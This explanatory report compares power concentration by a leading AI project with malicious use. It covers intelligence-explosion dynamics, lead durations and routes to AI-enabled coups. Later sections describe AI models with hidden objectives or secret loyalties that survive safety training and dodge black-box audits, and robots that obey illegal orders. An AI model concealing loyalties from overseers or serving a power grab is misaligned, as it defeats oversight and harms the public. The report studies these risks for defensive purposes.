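# Is a leading AI project a greater threat to the distribution of power than malicious users, and what does racing change?

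## What does the claim say, and what does it compare?

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could change who holds power in two ways. It could spread dangerous abilities to many people, a few of whom want to hurt others. It could also give one organisation abilities that nobody else has. Both worries are older than today's AI systems. Around the turn of the century, the computer scientist Bill Joy warned that new technologies would put mass destruction within reach of individuals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *What is a Singleton?* (2005) described how a single agency with a decisive technological lead might come to run the world.

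In this report, a *frontier project* is an organisation, private or public, that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability of the time. *Malicious use* is the use of AI by people who intend serious harm. Unless otherwise stated, the term covers only use by individuals and small groups outside frontier projects. *Power concentration* means that a few people make the important decisions and nobody else can check or remove them. A *race* is competition in which each developer gains by being first and so has a reason to spend less time on safety.

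The claim is that a leading AI project threatens the distribution of power more than terrorists do. On this view, the developers most likely to gain overwhelming power in the near term are well-resourced and mean well, such as a university, company or state that set out to build something useful and got so far ahead that nobody could stop it. Small groups that want to do harm may kill people, perhaps very many, but they are unlikely to end up in charge. The leading project's good intentions offer weak protection, since intentions change and people inside the project may not share them. Competition makes this worse, because a developer that fears coming second has less patience for safeguards.

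Among people who run frontier projects, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to making this claim. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered on 26 January 2026, separates "misuse for destruction" by individuals and small organisations from "misuse for seizing power", which he expects mostly from larger and more established actors. He worries about the seizure of power "likely substantially more so". But the actor that worries him most is not one whose intentions he trusts. He puts the Chinese Communist Party first, partly because it already runs an autocratic surveillance state, followed by democracies with competitive AI, undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and AI companies, including his own. He does not list universities. The essay supports the comparison between large and small actors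 well, but only partly supports the part about good intentions.

### Four premises

The claim bundles together four premises:

1. A single project could gain a decisive strategic advantage, which is roughly a lead large enough to dominate the world.
2. Good intentions would not reliably stop that project from concentrating power.
3. Small malicious groups are much less able to gain such an advantage.
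4. Racing makes the danger from the leading project worse.

Each of these could turn out false while the others hold, and different evidence bears on each.

Whether one project could get that far ahead depends partly on technology and partly on timing. Mateusz, in a post for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, separates a theoretical thesis from a practical one. The theoretical thesis is that some possible AI technology would give a present-day superpower a decisive strategic advantage. The practical thesis is that the United States can gain that advantage in present circumstances, and soon enough to justify the investment. Someone can accept the theoretical thesis without accepting the practical one. The claim depends on the practical thesis holding for some project, though not necessarily for the United States.

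Much then depends on whether there is an *intelligence explosion*, meaning very fast AI progress caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. A project's *lead* is how far it is ahead of the next project, measured in either months or capability. In an ordinary year, a three-month lead may mean only slightly more capable systems, but during an intelligence explosion it may mean systems several generations ahead.

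The premise about good intentions is easier to defend than it may look, because it does not require the leading project to turn tyrannical. A kind ruler whom nobody can remove has still concentrated power. *Extreme power concentration*, a problem profile from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, counts the political disempowerment of everyone else as a harm even under a benevolent dictator. An organisation's declared purpose is also poor evidence of what an insider might do. For example, an insider might deliberately give an AI system a *secret loyalty*, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group.

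To refute the premise about small malicious groups, a critic has to describe how such a group could gain lasting control. Describing how it could cause mass death is not enough, however plausible the account.

The premise about racing is the least obvious of the four. Close competition can make a decisive lead less likely, even as it makes every developer more careless, and an 80,000 Hours profile lists sustained commercial competition among the forces that push against concentration of power. But a race can also end in a merger. In an invented scenario from the same profile, the US government fears that China will overtake it and consolidates all American AI development under one classified council. That would be a *centralised project*, the only project doing frontier training for a country or group of countries. The premise is therefore about racing's net effect, and no general argument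 about competition can settle whether that effect is to concentrate power or disperse it.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the singleton

Bostrom introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage* in *Superintelligence* (2014). By his definition, an actor has one when its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for "complete world domination". Even a project that could bankrupt every competitor, or a country that could win any war it chose to fight, would not necessarily have one.

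People who argue for winning the race tend to use softer words. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give "a decisive economic and military advantage". Amodei, in an earlier essay, wrote of "robust military superiority". Mateusz treats these phrases as equivalent to Bostrom's term. That seems too generous because, as Mateusz goes on to argue, a country can have military superiority without being able to rule any other.

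The advantage is also relative, because it depends on how far a system's owner is ahead of everybody who might resist, rather than on how capable the system is in absolute terms. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry in the effective altruism movement's reference wiki, points out that a technology good enough to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be good enough now.

A *singleton*, in Bostrom's sense, is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it can exert effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. A decisive lead is one way to create a singleton, since an agency that had one could use its technology to keep others from catching up. But having such a lead is not the same as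 forming a singleton, because the holder might never use it.

A singleton is also different from power concentration. Bostrom's examples of a singleton include a democratic world republic as well as a world dictatorship, and in the republic the inhabitants or their representatives could decide what the singleton does. Conversely, a dictator who uses AI to take over one country has concentrated power there without creating a singleton. 80,000 Hours similarly points out that no institution today, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions, so a successful power grab over one institution may still fall far short of controlling the future.

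Bostrom thinks singletons can be good, bad or neutral, and he lists preventing arms races among their benefits. His main worry is that a bad singleton would have no states outside it to correct it. When a single state goes wrong, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for its reformers.

### Damage and control

People arguing about AI and power often conflate the damage an actor can do with the control it can gain and keep. Bostrom's two powers of a singleton make a convenient test for control. An actor has control if it can defeat threats to its own position and can make people do what it decides, next year as well as today. It needs neither power to do damage. For example, an attack that destroys the attacker along with the victims does damage without giving the attacker any control.

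The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo is a small-scale example of the gap between causing harm and gaining power. Its members released the nerve gas sarin in the Tokyo subway in March 1995. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) gives 13 dead by the end of the day and 5,800 seriously injured, while Amodei gives 14 dead and hundreds injured. On either count the cult did terrible harm, but the attack brought it no closer to governing Japan.

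In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) led an online reading group through Bostrom's chapter on the subject. One participant suggested that the United States could have dominated the world if it had attacked Soviet cities during the first year in which it alone had atomic bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would hardly have crippled it. They disagreed about whether the damage would have given the United States control, and counting bombs can't settle that. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world this way, a small group involved in the effort would have found it hard to do the same. The people who run a state or a company therefore don't automatically hold its advantage themselves.

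The table gives rough grades for five kinds of actor, on the assumption that AI systems keep improving.

| Actor | Damage it could do | Control it could gain and keep | What explains the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lone attacker | Low today; very high if AI supplies expert skill in biology | Almost none | Nobody has a reason to obey the attacker afterwards |
| Terrorist group | Moderate today; very high with the same help | Low, at most local and temporary | States can outfight it and outlast it |
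| University laboratory | High, by accident or careless publication | Low, unless it trains at the frontier | It has knowledge but no means of enforcement |
| Company | High, through accident, theft of its models or misuse by customers | Potentially high | It has the systems but lacks the legitimacy of a state |
| State | Very high already | Highest | It already has an army, police, taxes and courts |

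The laboratory's grade for damage is based on an example from Hendrycks and colleagues, in which a research team eager to speed up medical progress publishes an AI system that someone else uses to design weapons. The team would have contributed to a catastrophe without intending to and without gaining power over anyone. The company's grades are based mostly on Amodei. He writes that AI companies control large data centres, train the best models, know most about how to use them and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of users every day. He adds that they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state, so much of what they would need to do to build an autocracy would be illegal or at least very suspicious.

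States have a lot of power over both what gets destroyed and what people do, but even they can have a great deal of the first kind of power and rather little of the second. Mateusz cites the American wars in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq, in which the far more powerful side failed to install or keep the government it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have stone-age technology and have driven off every attempt at contact. This example is weaker, since industrial countries have little to gain there and have not tried very hard, but the wars are enough to support the point.

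### Where the categories clash

Writers on AI risk put the same events under different headings. Hendrycks and colleagues divide catastrophic AI risk into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They place concentration of power under malicious use, as "top-down" misuse by governments and corporations, in contrast to "bottom-up" misuse by citizens. 80,000 Hours covers power concentration in one profile and weapons of mass destruction in another, *Catastrophic AI misuse*. It separates the two by the kind of outcome rather than the size of the actor, since the misuse profile counts states as possible misusers alongside groups and individuals. Amodei uses the word "misuse" for both dangers and separates them by purpose.

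Hendrycks and colleagues have a reason to discuss terrorism and the concentration of power together, since measures against one danger can worsen the other. They point out that fear of terrorism could lead governments to adopt intense surveillance and restrict AI to a trusted minority, which could then become a totalitarian regime. But their definition of malicious use requires an intention to cause harm, so it poorly fits a government that only wanted to stop terrorists or a company that believed it was protecting its users. The claim is about such actors. Classifying them as malicious users would remove the comparison, because the well-meaning project and the terrorist would both be examples of malicious use.

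This report therefore treats power concentration and malicious use as separate dangers, as 80,000 Hours does, and uses the narrower definition of malicious use given above. That definition excludes a state that builds a biological weapon with AI and a president who uses AI to stay in office. The distinction also matters for surveys of experts, where a high score for "misuse" may reflect fear of dictators, terrorists or both.

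### Why the near term matters

The claim is limited to the near term, and it would be much weaker without that limit, because dangerous abilities spread beyond the project that first develops them. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) models what happens as developers learn to get more performance out of the same amount of computing. More actors can afford a system of a given quality, which is called the access effect. Every actor, including the richest, also gets a better system for the same money, which is called the performance effect. In the paper's illustration, the largest investor reaches a capability first, and has moved well beyond it by the time a competitor with a moderate budget reaches it.

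The near term is thus the period of *exclusive access*, when only a few people in a few organisations can use the most capable AI systems. 80,000 Hours thinks that large companies and governments, such as the US and Chinese governments, are the most likely to control AI that can create new weapons, and that terrorists and rogue states are less likely to have it. Its profile adds that they might still get such AI by using prompts to get past a system's safeguards, stealing a system, or taking an *open-weight model*, whose developer has published the trained parameters so that anyone with enough hardware can run and alter it.

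Diffusion affects damage and control differently. As abilities spread, small groups can do more damage. A lethal virus is just as lethal when a richer laboratory has better systems, unless that laboratory has used its head start to build defences. Control, however, depends on relative position, and the performance effect keeps the leaders in front. Over time, malicious users should therefore become more dangerous to life without becoming much more likely to gain control, at least as long as the largest investors keep investing.

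Mateusz argues that the longer a decisive technology takes to arrive, the more chance and unforeseen events will decide who gets it first, which makes the leader harder to forecast. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, but his prediction has no date and is compatible with nothing of the kind happening this century. In early 2026, Amodei wrote that AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields could be one or two years away, though it might take considerably longer. If he is roughly right, the candidates for a decisive lead are the companies and states that already have the data centres, but if he is wrong by decades, today's frontier projects are a poor guide to who the candidates will be.

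## Could one project get so far ahead that nobody could catch it?

Most leads in AI have been short. When a company releases the best model in the world, a better one usually follows within weeks or months, often from a competitor. For one project to become impossible to catch, its lead would have to grow faster than the others could close it. Most writers who think this could happen point to the feedback loop behind an intelligence explosion.

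### How a small lead could grow

Training a frontier system takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. When training ends, the project can use the same machines to run a very large number of copies at once. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson estimate how many in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They think a developer able to train a frontier system in 2025 could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies, and that the number would reach many millions within a few years.

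If each copy can do a researcher's job, the project gains an enormous research staff. The copies look for better *software*, which here means everything except the chips: algorithms, training methods, data and the tools around a model. Better software lets the same machines run more copies, or cleverer ones, which speeds up the next round of research. The leading project starts this process while its rivals still depend on human researchers.

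Each AI copy may do less work than a human expert. If a copy needs thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thought, ten million copies would do the work of only a few thousand people, as Forethought notes. Copies should get faster as the software improves, so their slowness probably delays the feedback loop rather than preventing it.

Revenue can also widen a lead. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) describe a slower loop in which better systems bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips and data, which produce better systems. They think this is already happening inside AI companies.

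The leader's rivals can run both loops too. The essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of every major American frontier project will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands and then hundreds of thousands, starting within a year or two. If they all automate at about the same time, the leader's only advantage is a head start of months. Whether that head start matters depends on how the loop behaves once it is running.

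### When does the loop speed up?

Even if AI systems did all AI research, progress might not keep accelerating, because good ideas become harder to find. In a toy example from Forethought, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency. The same machines can then run two researchers, and four after the next doubling. Whether progress accelerates depends on how many more papers each doubling takes than the last.

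| Doubling | AI researchers at work | Papers needed if ideas run out quickly | Months taken | Papers needed if ideas run out slowly | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, progress slows down even though the staff keeps growing. If each takes only one and a half times as many, progress speeds up and, in theory, becomes infinite after eight months. Real software would reach physical limits long before that.

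Economists summarise the difference with the returns to research, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles each time total research effort doubles. For example, if twice the researchers produce four times the efficiency, *r* is 2 (Ho and Whitfill, 2025, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*). The loop speeds itself up only if *r* is above 1. In the table, *r* is about 0.6 when ideas run out quickly and about 1.7 when they run out slowly.

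The loop can still be dangerous when *r* is below 1. Suppose automation has cut the time for the first doubling to one month. If *r* is 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software improves about thirtyfold in a bit under a year. If *r* is 3, the same four doublings take 19, 12, 8 and 5 days.

Forethought thinks *r* is probably above 1. Its best evidence is Epoch AI's analysis of image recognition, which compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers and estimated *r* at 1.4, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Estimates for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. I would not rely heavily on any of these estimates. The number of researchers is a crude measure of effort, and compute was growing throughout, so some of the gains attributed to better ideas may have come from bigger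 machines.

That matters because experiments need compute. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, model a project that has fully automated its research but gets no new compute. In their model, the growth rate of *S*, the level of software, is proportional to *S*^(*λα* − *β*). Here *α* is how strongly research output responds to extra AI labour when compute for experiments stays fixed, *λ* allows for researchers duplicating one another's work, and *β* is how quickly improvements get harder to find. Growth speeds up if *λα* is larger than *β*, and *r* is the ratio *λα*/*β*. If the need for experiments halves *α*, *r* halves too.

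After adjusting for this, they estimate that *r* is between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They think the loop is about 60% likely to fit more than three years of AI progress, at recent rates, into less than one year. They put the chance of fitting in more than ten years of progress at about 20%. Their scenario has no pauses for safety checks or legal advice, and they call the whole analysis a back-of-the-envelope calculation with a good deal of guesswork.

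The assumption most open to challenge is that extra thinking can always make up for some of the missing compute. If researchers need machines to do their work, a project that multiplies its researchers a thousandfold will mostly leave them waiting for machines. Cunningham and colleagues report that an attempt to measure how far thinking can replace compute was inconclusive. They also cite evidence that many algorithmic improvements help mainly in very large training runs, so a project with good ideas and a fixed stock of chips might be unable to use them. Shortages of data, or of human judgement about what is worth trying, could also stall the loop. But two members of the group, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

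### From months to multiples

Suppose a project's capability doubles every *d* months, and its nearest rival follows the same path *L* months later. The leader is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*L*/*d*). With a three-month lead, that factor is about 1.7 if capability doubles every four months, 8 if every month, and 64 if every half month.

The formula assumes a steady pace, which an intelligence explosion would not have. Forethought's toy example better shows the effect of acceleration. In it, two projects start the loop three months apart. If ideas run out slowly, the leader is ahead by a factor of 4 when it finishes its second doubling, 16 after its fifth, and 64 after its eighth, a little over seven months in. If ideas run out quickly, the same head start never puts it ahead by more than a factor of 2, and the two projects are level for longer and longer stretches. Whether a fixed head start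 turns into a widening gap therefore depends on the growth condition.

A 64-fold lead in research capacity is not necessarily decisive. In the toy example, it means 64 times as many identical researchers running on the same machines, and nobody knows how many such researchers it takes to defeat an army or win an election. Large ratios also shrink when converted into other quantities. Davidson and Houlden cite a guess by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt that a millionfold increase in *effective compute*, which combines compute with software efficiency, might provide a thousand times as many AI researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He guesses that each would also outclass the best human expert by about three times the margin between that expert and a typical one. That workforce would be extraordinary, but it would not be a million times as good at anything in particular.

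The advantage may also be larger in some kinds of work than in others. Cunningham and colleagues expect acceleration to come first in work that a computer can easily check, such as programming and mathematics. A project could be years ahead in writing software but only slightly ahead in running a factory or persuading a general.

### How long leads have lasted

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It worked out which model had the highest score on each date from March 2023 to June 2026. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for 352 days. Seventeen models have led since then, each for less than 100 days and for a median of about seven weeks.

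This count is about models. Companies stay in first place longer because they often replace their own leading model with a better one. OpenAI's o1-mini took first place in September 2024 and kept it for 96 days, until OpenAI released o1, which kept it for another 98, so the company led for 194 days in total. But Epoch counts any difference in score as a change of leader, however small. By June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro stood at 161.3 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 161.0, and the uncertainty range around each score was more than ten points wide, which left little basis for calling either company the leader.

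The best score rose by about 1.3 points a month between August 2025 and April 2026, which gives a rough way to convert gaps in scores into months. In April 2026, Meta's Muse Spark scored 154.6 and the best available model scored 157.9, so Meta was about two and a half months behind. Artificial Analysis (2026), which compiles a different index, ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third in early September.

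The gap between countries is wider. Epoch AI found that every leading model since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. If capability doubles every four months at today's pace, a seven-month lead makes the leading model about 3 times as capable. If capability doubled every half month, the same lead would make it about 16,000 times as capable.

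All these figures depend on release dates, and a company can use a model for some time before selling it. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, looked at a chart of OpenAI researchers' spending on coding agents, which are AI systems that write and edit programs by themselves. Spending jumped in late July 2026, and his best guess is that staff first got access then to the model OpenAI later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, they had it about a month before any customer did. That head start is modest, but it would be longer if a company kept its best systems to itself, and an index of released models would not show it.

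### Who has the compute?

Compute could make a lead last even when ideas leak, because a rival can copy an algorithm much faster than it can build a data centre. Good comparisons between companies are scarce. Cunningham and colleagues list figures they would like AI companies to publish, including such basic ones as how much compute went into each model since 2024 and how research spending divides between people and machines.

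Epoch's data on individual models suggest that the largest training run doesn't always produce the best model, and that a much smaller one can reach the frontier of less than a year earlier. By Epoch's estimates, which it labels speculative, xAI's Grok 4 took about seven and a half times as much compute to train as GPT-5. Grok 4 came out a month earlier and scored three points lower. In April 2026, eight months after GPT-5 appeared, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that almost exactly matched its score with about a seventh of the training compute.

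But final training runs are a poor guide to who would win a research race. According to an Epoch estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, only about 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went on final training runs, and the rest went on experiments and other training that never directly reached a public product. Once the loop starts, a project also needs compute to run its AI researchers. In Davidson and Houlden's model, a project with more compute improves faster from the same starting point, so a follower with larger data centres could overtake a leader with better ideas. The world's stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a company has to more than triple its stock every year to keep its share.

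### Is the loop already speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to find out. They ask whether progress would now accelerate with no growth in human staff or compute, which they call self-sustaining acceleration. This happens if the product of three numbers is greater than 1:

- the return to research, or how fast software improves compared with how fast research effort grows
- how much research effort rises when AI systems become more capable
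- how much more capable AI systems become when software improves

The calculation uses a return to research of 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both been roughly tripling each year. Epoch's data give about 6.5 for the effect of software on capability. The effect of capability on research productivity then has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on Epoch's index would have to raise the productivity of AI research by more than about 15%.

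They estimate that each point has so far raised engineers' productivity by about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. Over roughly that period, Anthropic's engineers went from little measurable benefit to reporting that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. On these numbers, the loop does not yet sustain itself.

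The fourfold figure is probably too high, as the economists acknowledge. A METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be worth only 2% to 4% a point. But the 15% threshold is also uncertain. One estimate in the same paper has software efficiency improving tenfold a year rather than threefold. With that change alone, the formula gives a threshold of about 7%, below the 9% estimate. An average over more than a year also hides any recent rise, and the economists think the effect has been getting stronger. The calculation is therefore better evidence that the loop was weak in 2025 than that it will still be weak in 2027.

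Other measures of automation are rising quickly, but most of them come from the companies themselves. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from copying short snippets out of chatbots to using agents that write whole files. Its engineers merged about eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the models of 2025. The company's R&D Automation Index, introduced in September 2026, relies on Anthropic rating its own work, so outsiders can do little to check it. At OpenAI, the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Researchers evidently find the agents useful, but spending doesn't measure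 how much faster the research goes.

METR ran a more independent test, described in The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, using a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Contributors had already made training 33 times faster in 82 steps, and METR estimated that each further 1% had taken about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. It then gave six AI models the optimised program and up to $10,000 each to improve it, but they made only small contributions. The test was hard because people had already found the easy improvements, but work at a frontier project is hard too.

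### Would the others catch up?

In May 2026 the computer scientist Stuart Russell testified as an expert witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI. ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026) reports him saying that whichever company first developed artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can match skilled humans at any mental work, "would have a very big advantage" and a growing lead over everyone else. Musk's lawyers were paying him $5,000 an hour, and the report gives no calculation behind the claim, so the testimony is an eminent researcher's opinion and adds no new evidence. Still, the claim fairly describes what the feedback loop implies if *r* is above 1. Cunningham and colleagues also think small differences in technical skill could lead to large gaps in capability and power.

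Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that the first project to reach AGI would completely dominate the others. This seems right if the lead is small, such as a factor of 1.7, because a rival with slightly weaker AI can still use it to find holes in its own defences, design weapons and continue its research. Their view is much less reassuring if the lead is a factor of several thousand, and they acknowledge that an intelligence explosion would support the belief that AGI brings a decisive strategic advantage.

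Followers also benefit as AI technology spreads, including through open-weight models, and they can steal what they cannot develop. A rival that steals the leading model closes most of the gap at once, although it still needs enough compute to run the model. The essay *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* gives the example of Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking operation that spent years inside critical American infrastructure before anyone noticed. It concludes that no state can be confident of winning, because none can know what its rivals have built or stolen.

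But diffusion may be too slow for followers to catch up. Chinese developers have needed about seven months to match American models. Davidson and Houlden think it about 40% likely that full automation would squeeze three or more years of progress into four months or less. If that happened and followers still took seven months, they would end up at least three years' worth of progress behind. The leader could also slow diffusion by publishing less and keeping its best models for internal use.

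Diminishing returns would eventually help the followers, because a leader that reached the limits of software efficiency first would slow down while the others kept improving. Davidson and Houlden guess that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient before it reached those limits. Rivals might also try to stop the leader through sabotage or even war. *Don't Bet the Future* warns that a nuclear power which believed it was losing might take extreme measures. The leader also needs permission to build data centres. Local opposition helped to cancel at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

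On present evidence, a permanent lead looks unlikely, but a temporary and very large one looks possible. Such a lead would require returns to research to stay above 1 for several months, and rivals to be unable to copy or steal the results during that time. Nobody has observed a frontier project under those conditions, so the short leads of the past three years are weaker evidence against a large lead than they seem. A project that was far ahead for only six months could still gain a lasting advantage if it used that time to do something its rivals could not undo when they caught up.

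## How could a lead in AI become power over a state or the world?

An AI project six months ahead of its rivals still has no army, police or right to tax. To rule, its leaders would need soldiers to carry out orders, officials to collect taxes and workers to produce something worth taxing, as rulers always have. All of these people can refuse, leak, strike or work slowly. In October 1973, for example, the two most senior officials in the US Justice Department left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor who was investigating President Nixon. A third official dismissed him anyway, but the refusals turned the dismissal into a national scandal.

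Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this constraint by doing the work of the people who might refuse. A small group, or even one person, could then seize control of a state, including an established democracy. They think leaders of frontier projects, heads of state and military officials are the most likely to try. AI workforces loyal to one leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the best systems would each raise the risk. All three depend on AI far more capable than 2025 systems, able to outperform top human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy.

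### How large could an AI workforce be?

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers the largest AI company could run in 2030. They start from Epoch AI's forecast that this company will have computing power equivalent to about 100 million H100s, AI chips that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Each H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 operations a second, and a company gets about 40% of that in practice, so together they would supply roughly 10^23 operations a second. Estimates of the computation in a human brain range from 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second. If an AI system needs as much computation as a brain to do the same work, the company could run between one million workers (10^23 ÷ 10^17) and ten billion (10^23 ÷ 10^13).

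An AI system can work all 8,760 hours in a year, while the average American employee works about 1,800. Adjusted for these hours, the company's AI workforce would be equivalent to 5 million to 50 billion people. The world's research and development workforce is equivalent to about 20 million full-time workers, so the company's would be between a quarter of that size and 2,500 times larger.

This estimate depends mostly on the assumption that AI will match the brain's efficiency. If AI needed a thousand times as much computation for the same work, the range would fall to between a thousand and ten million workers. A threefold error in the chip forecast would matter much less. The calculation also assumes that every chip is used to run workers, leaving none for training, experiments or paying customers. Davidson and colleagues still favour the upper end, partly because they expect AI software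 to become more efficient soon after automated research begins.

Even ten billion AI strategists could not physically guard a parliament, so a leader without human supporters would also need robots. Davidson and colleagues accept that the technology for robots that match people at every physical task is still a long way off. They cite a rough estimate that running a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour and that mass production could bring this below $1.

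### Soldiers and officials who cannot refuse

Davidson and colleagues call an AI workforce *singularly loyal* if it obeys one person or a small group. Such a workforce would threaten a state only if AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, the army or government used it widely, and the systems put their leader's orders above the law.

Military competition could lead to widespread use of military robots, since an army that keeps human soldiers may fear losing to one that does not. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a lethal weapon system with no human in control by 2030, according to 80,000 Hours. The robots could become loyal to a head of state without anyone planning a coup. In one scenario in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a head of state argues that military robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train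 the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but give them no clear rule for when the two conflict. As a result, the robots will carry out illegal orders in some situations.

A better rule is hard to write. In a constitutional crisis, a court and a president may disagree about what the law requires, and an AI system choosing between them may have only the information its operators gave it. Generals may also be reluctant to buy a weapon that can override their orders.

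Heads of state and senior commanders are best placed to exploit this kind of loyalty because they already have the authority to give orders. A company's chief executive could more easily demand it from the company's own AI researchers, but their obedience would not by itself give the executive military force.

A coup would not require a fully automated army. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981. Such small forces succeed when the rest of the army doesn't resist. But these were fragile states, and coups are very rare in mature democracies, so these numbers are a poor guide to the force needed to seize power in Washington.

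A leader could also use loyal AI to gain power without any robots. Governments have many legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a president could investigate every opponent's taxes and watch every critic, while leaving friends alone. AI officials could replace civil servants who might object, including those who run elections. After a takeover, a general strike would achieve little if AI did most of the work.

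### Loyalties that nobody has disclosed

A secret loyalty avoids the scrutiny that an openly loyal army would attract. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* gives three conditions for such a system to cause catastrophic harm. First, it has to serve the intended person, without training having distorted the loyalty into something else. Second, it has to hide this loyalty from its developers and overseers. Third, it has to be capable enough, and in the right position, to make a difference. The essay rates the first condition as met or nearly met and the second as the least certain. It predicts that the third will hold once AI systems can train their successors, because each generation could then pass the loyalty on to the next until one controlled an army's drones.

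Davidson and colleagues argue that executives of the leading project are the best placed to exploit this, because they control the development process and automation would leave fewer employees who might notice something odd. Government officials, senior staff and foreign spies could try too. Terrorists are much worse placed. *AI Integrity* (2026) compares several kinds of attacker and says that states have very high technical skill, almost unlimited budgets, and the ability to recruit insiders or break into networks. Insiders already have access. Terrorists have moderate skills and little money, and the only route the comparison lists for them is tampering with public data that a developer might use in training.

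Researchers have given models hidden objectives to test whether auditors can detect them. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues found that hidden behaviour could survive safety training. The following year, Marks and colleagues asked teams of auditors to uncover a model's hidden objective. According to Davidson and colleagues, teams with access to the training data found it, while a team that could only talk to the model did not.

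*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or loyalty to a particular country, and each trained not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and then submitted ten guesses. At least one guess was right in 35.5% of attempts when the investigator could only chat with the model. The best extra tool, which used another AI system to write many varied prompts, raised this to 58.0%. Ten guesses is generous, and some of the behaviours, like flattery, show up in ordinary conversation. Most of the improvement came on the models that were easiest to audit, and there was little on the hardest. Tools for examining a model's internal workings did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

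Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, trained three small models to favour one politician in narrow circumstances and to behave normally otherwise. Auditors who did not know which politician the models favoured found nothing with any of five questioning methods. When the auditors knew the politician's name, the best method still succeeded only 17% of the time on these models. Checking the training data worked much better. An AI monitor picked out suspicious examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although it made more mistakes as their share fell.

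These results suggest that a government is unlikely to detect a secret loyalty just by talking to an AI system, but has a better chance if it can insist on seeing the training records. They are weak evidence about a loyalty that could pursue someone's interests flexibly for years. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* distinguishes how widely a loyalty operates from how freely the system chooses what to do about it. Lamerton and Roger tested loyalties that operated narrowly, in models far smaller than frontier systems.

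At least one suggestive case comes from outside the laboratory. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, by Kwon and colleagues, mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. This doesn't prove that anyone intended the behavior, and users evidently discovered it.

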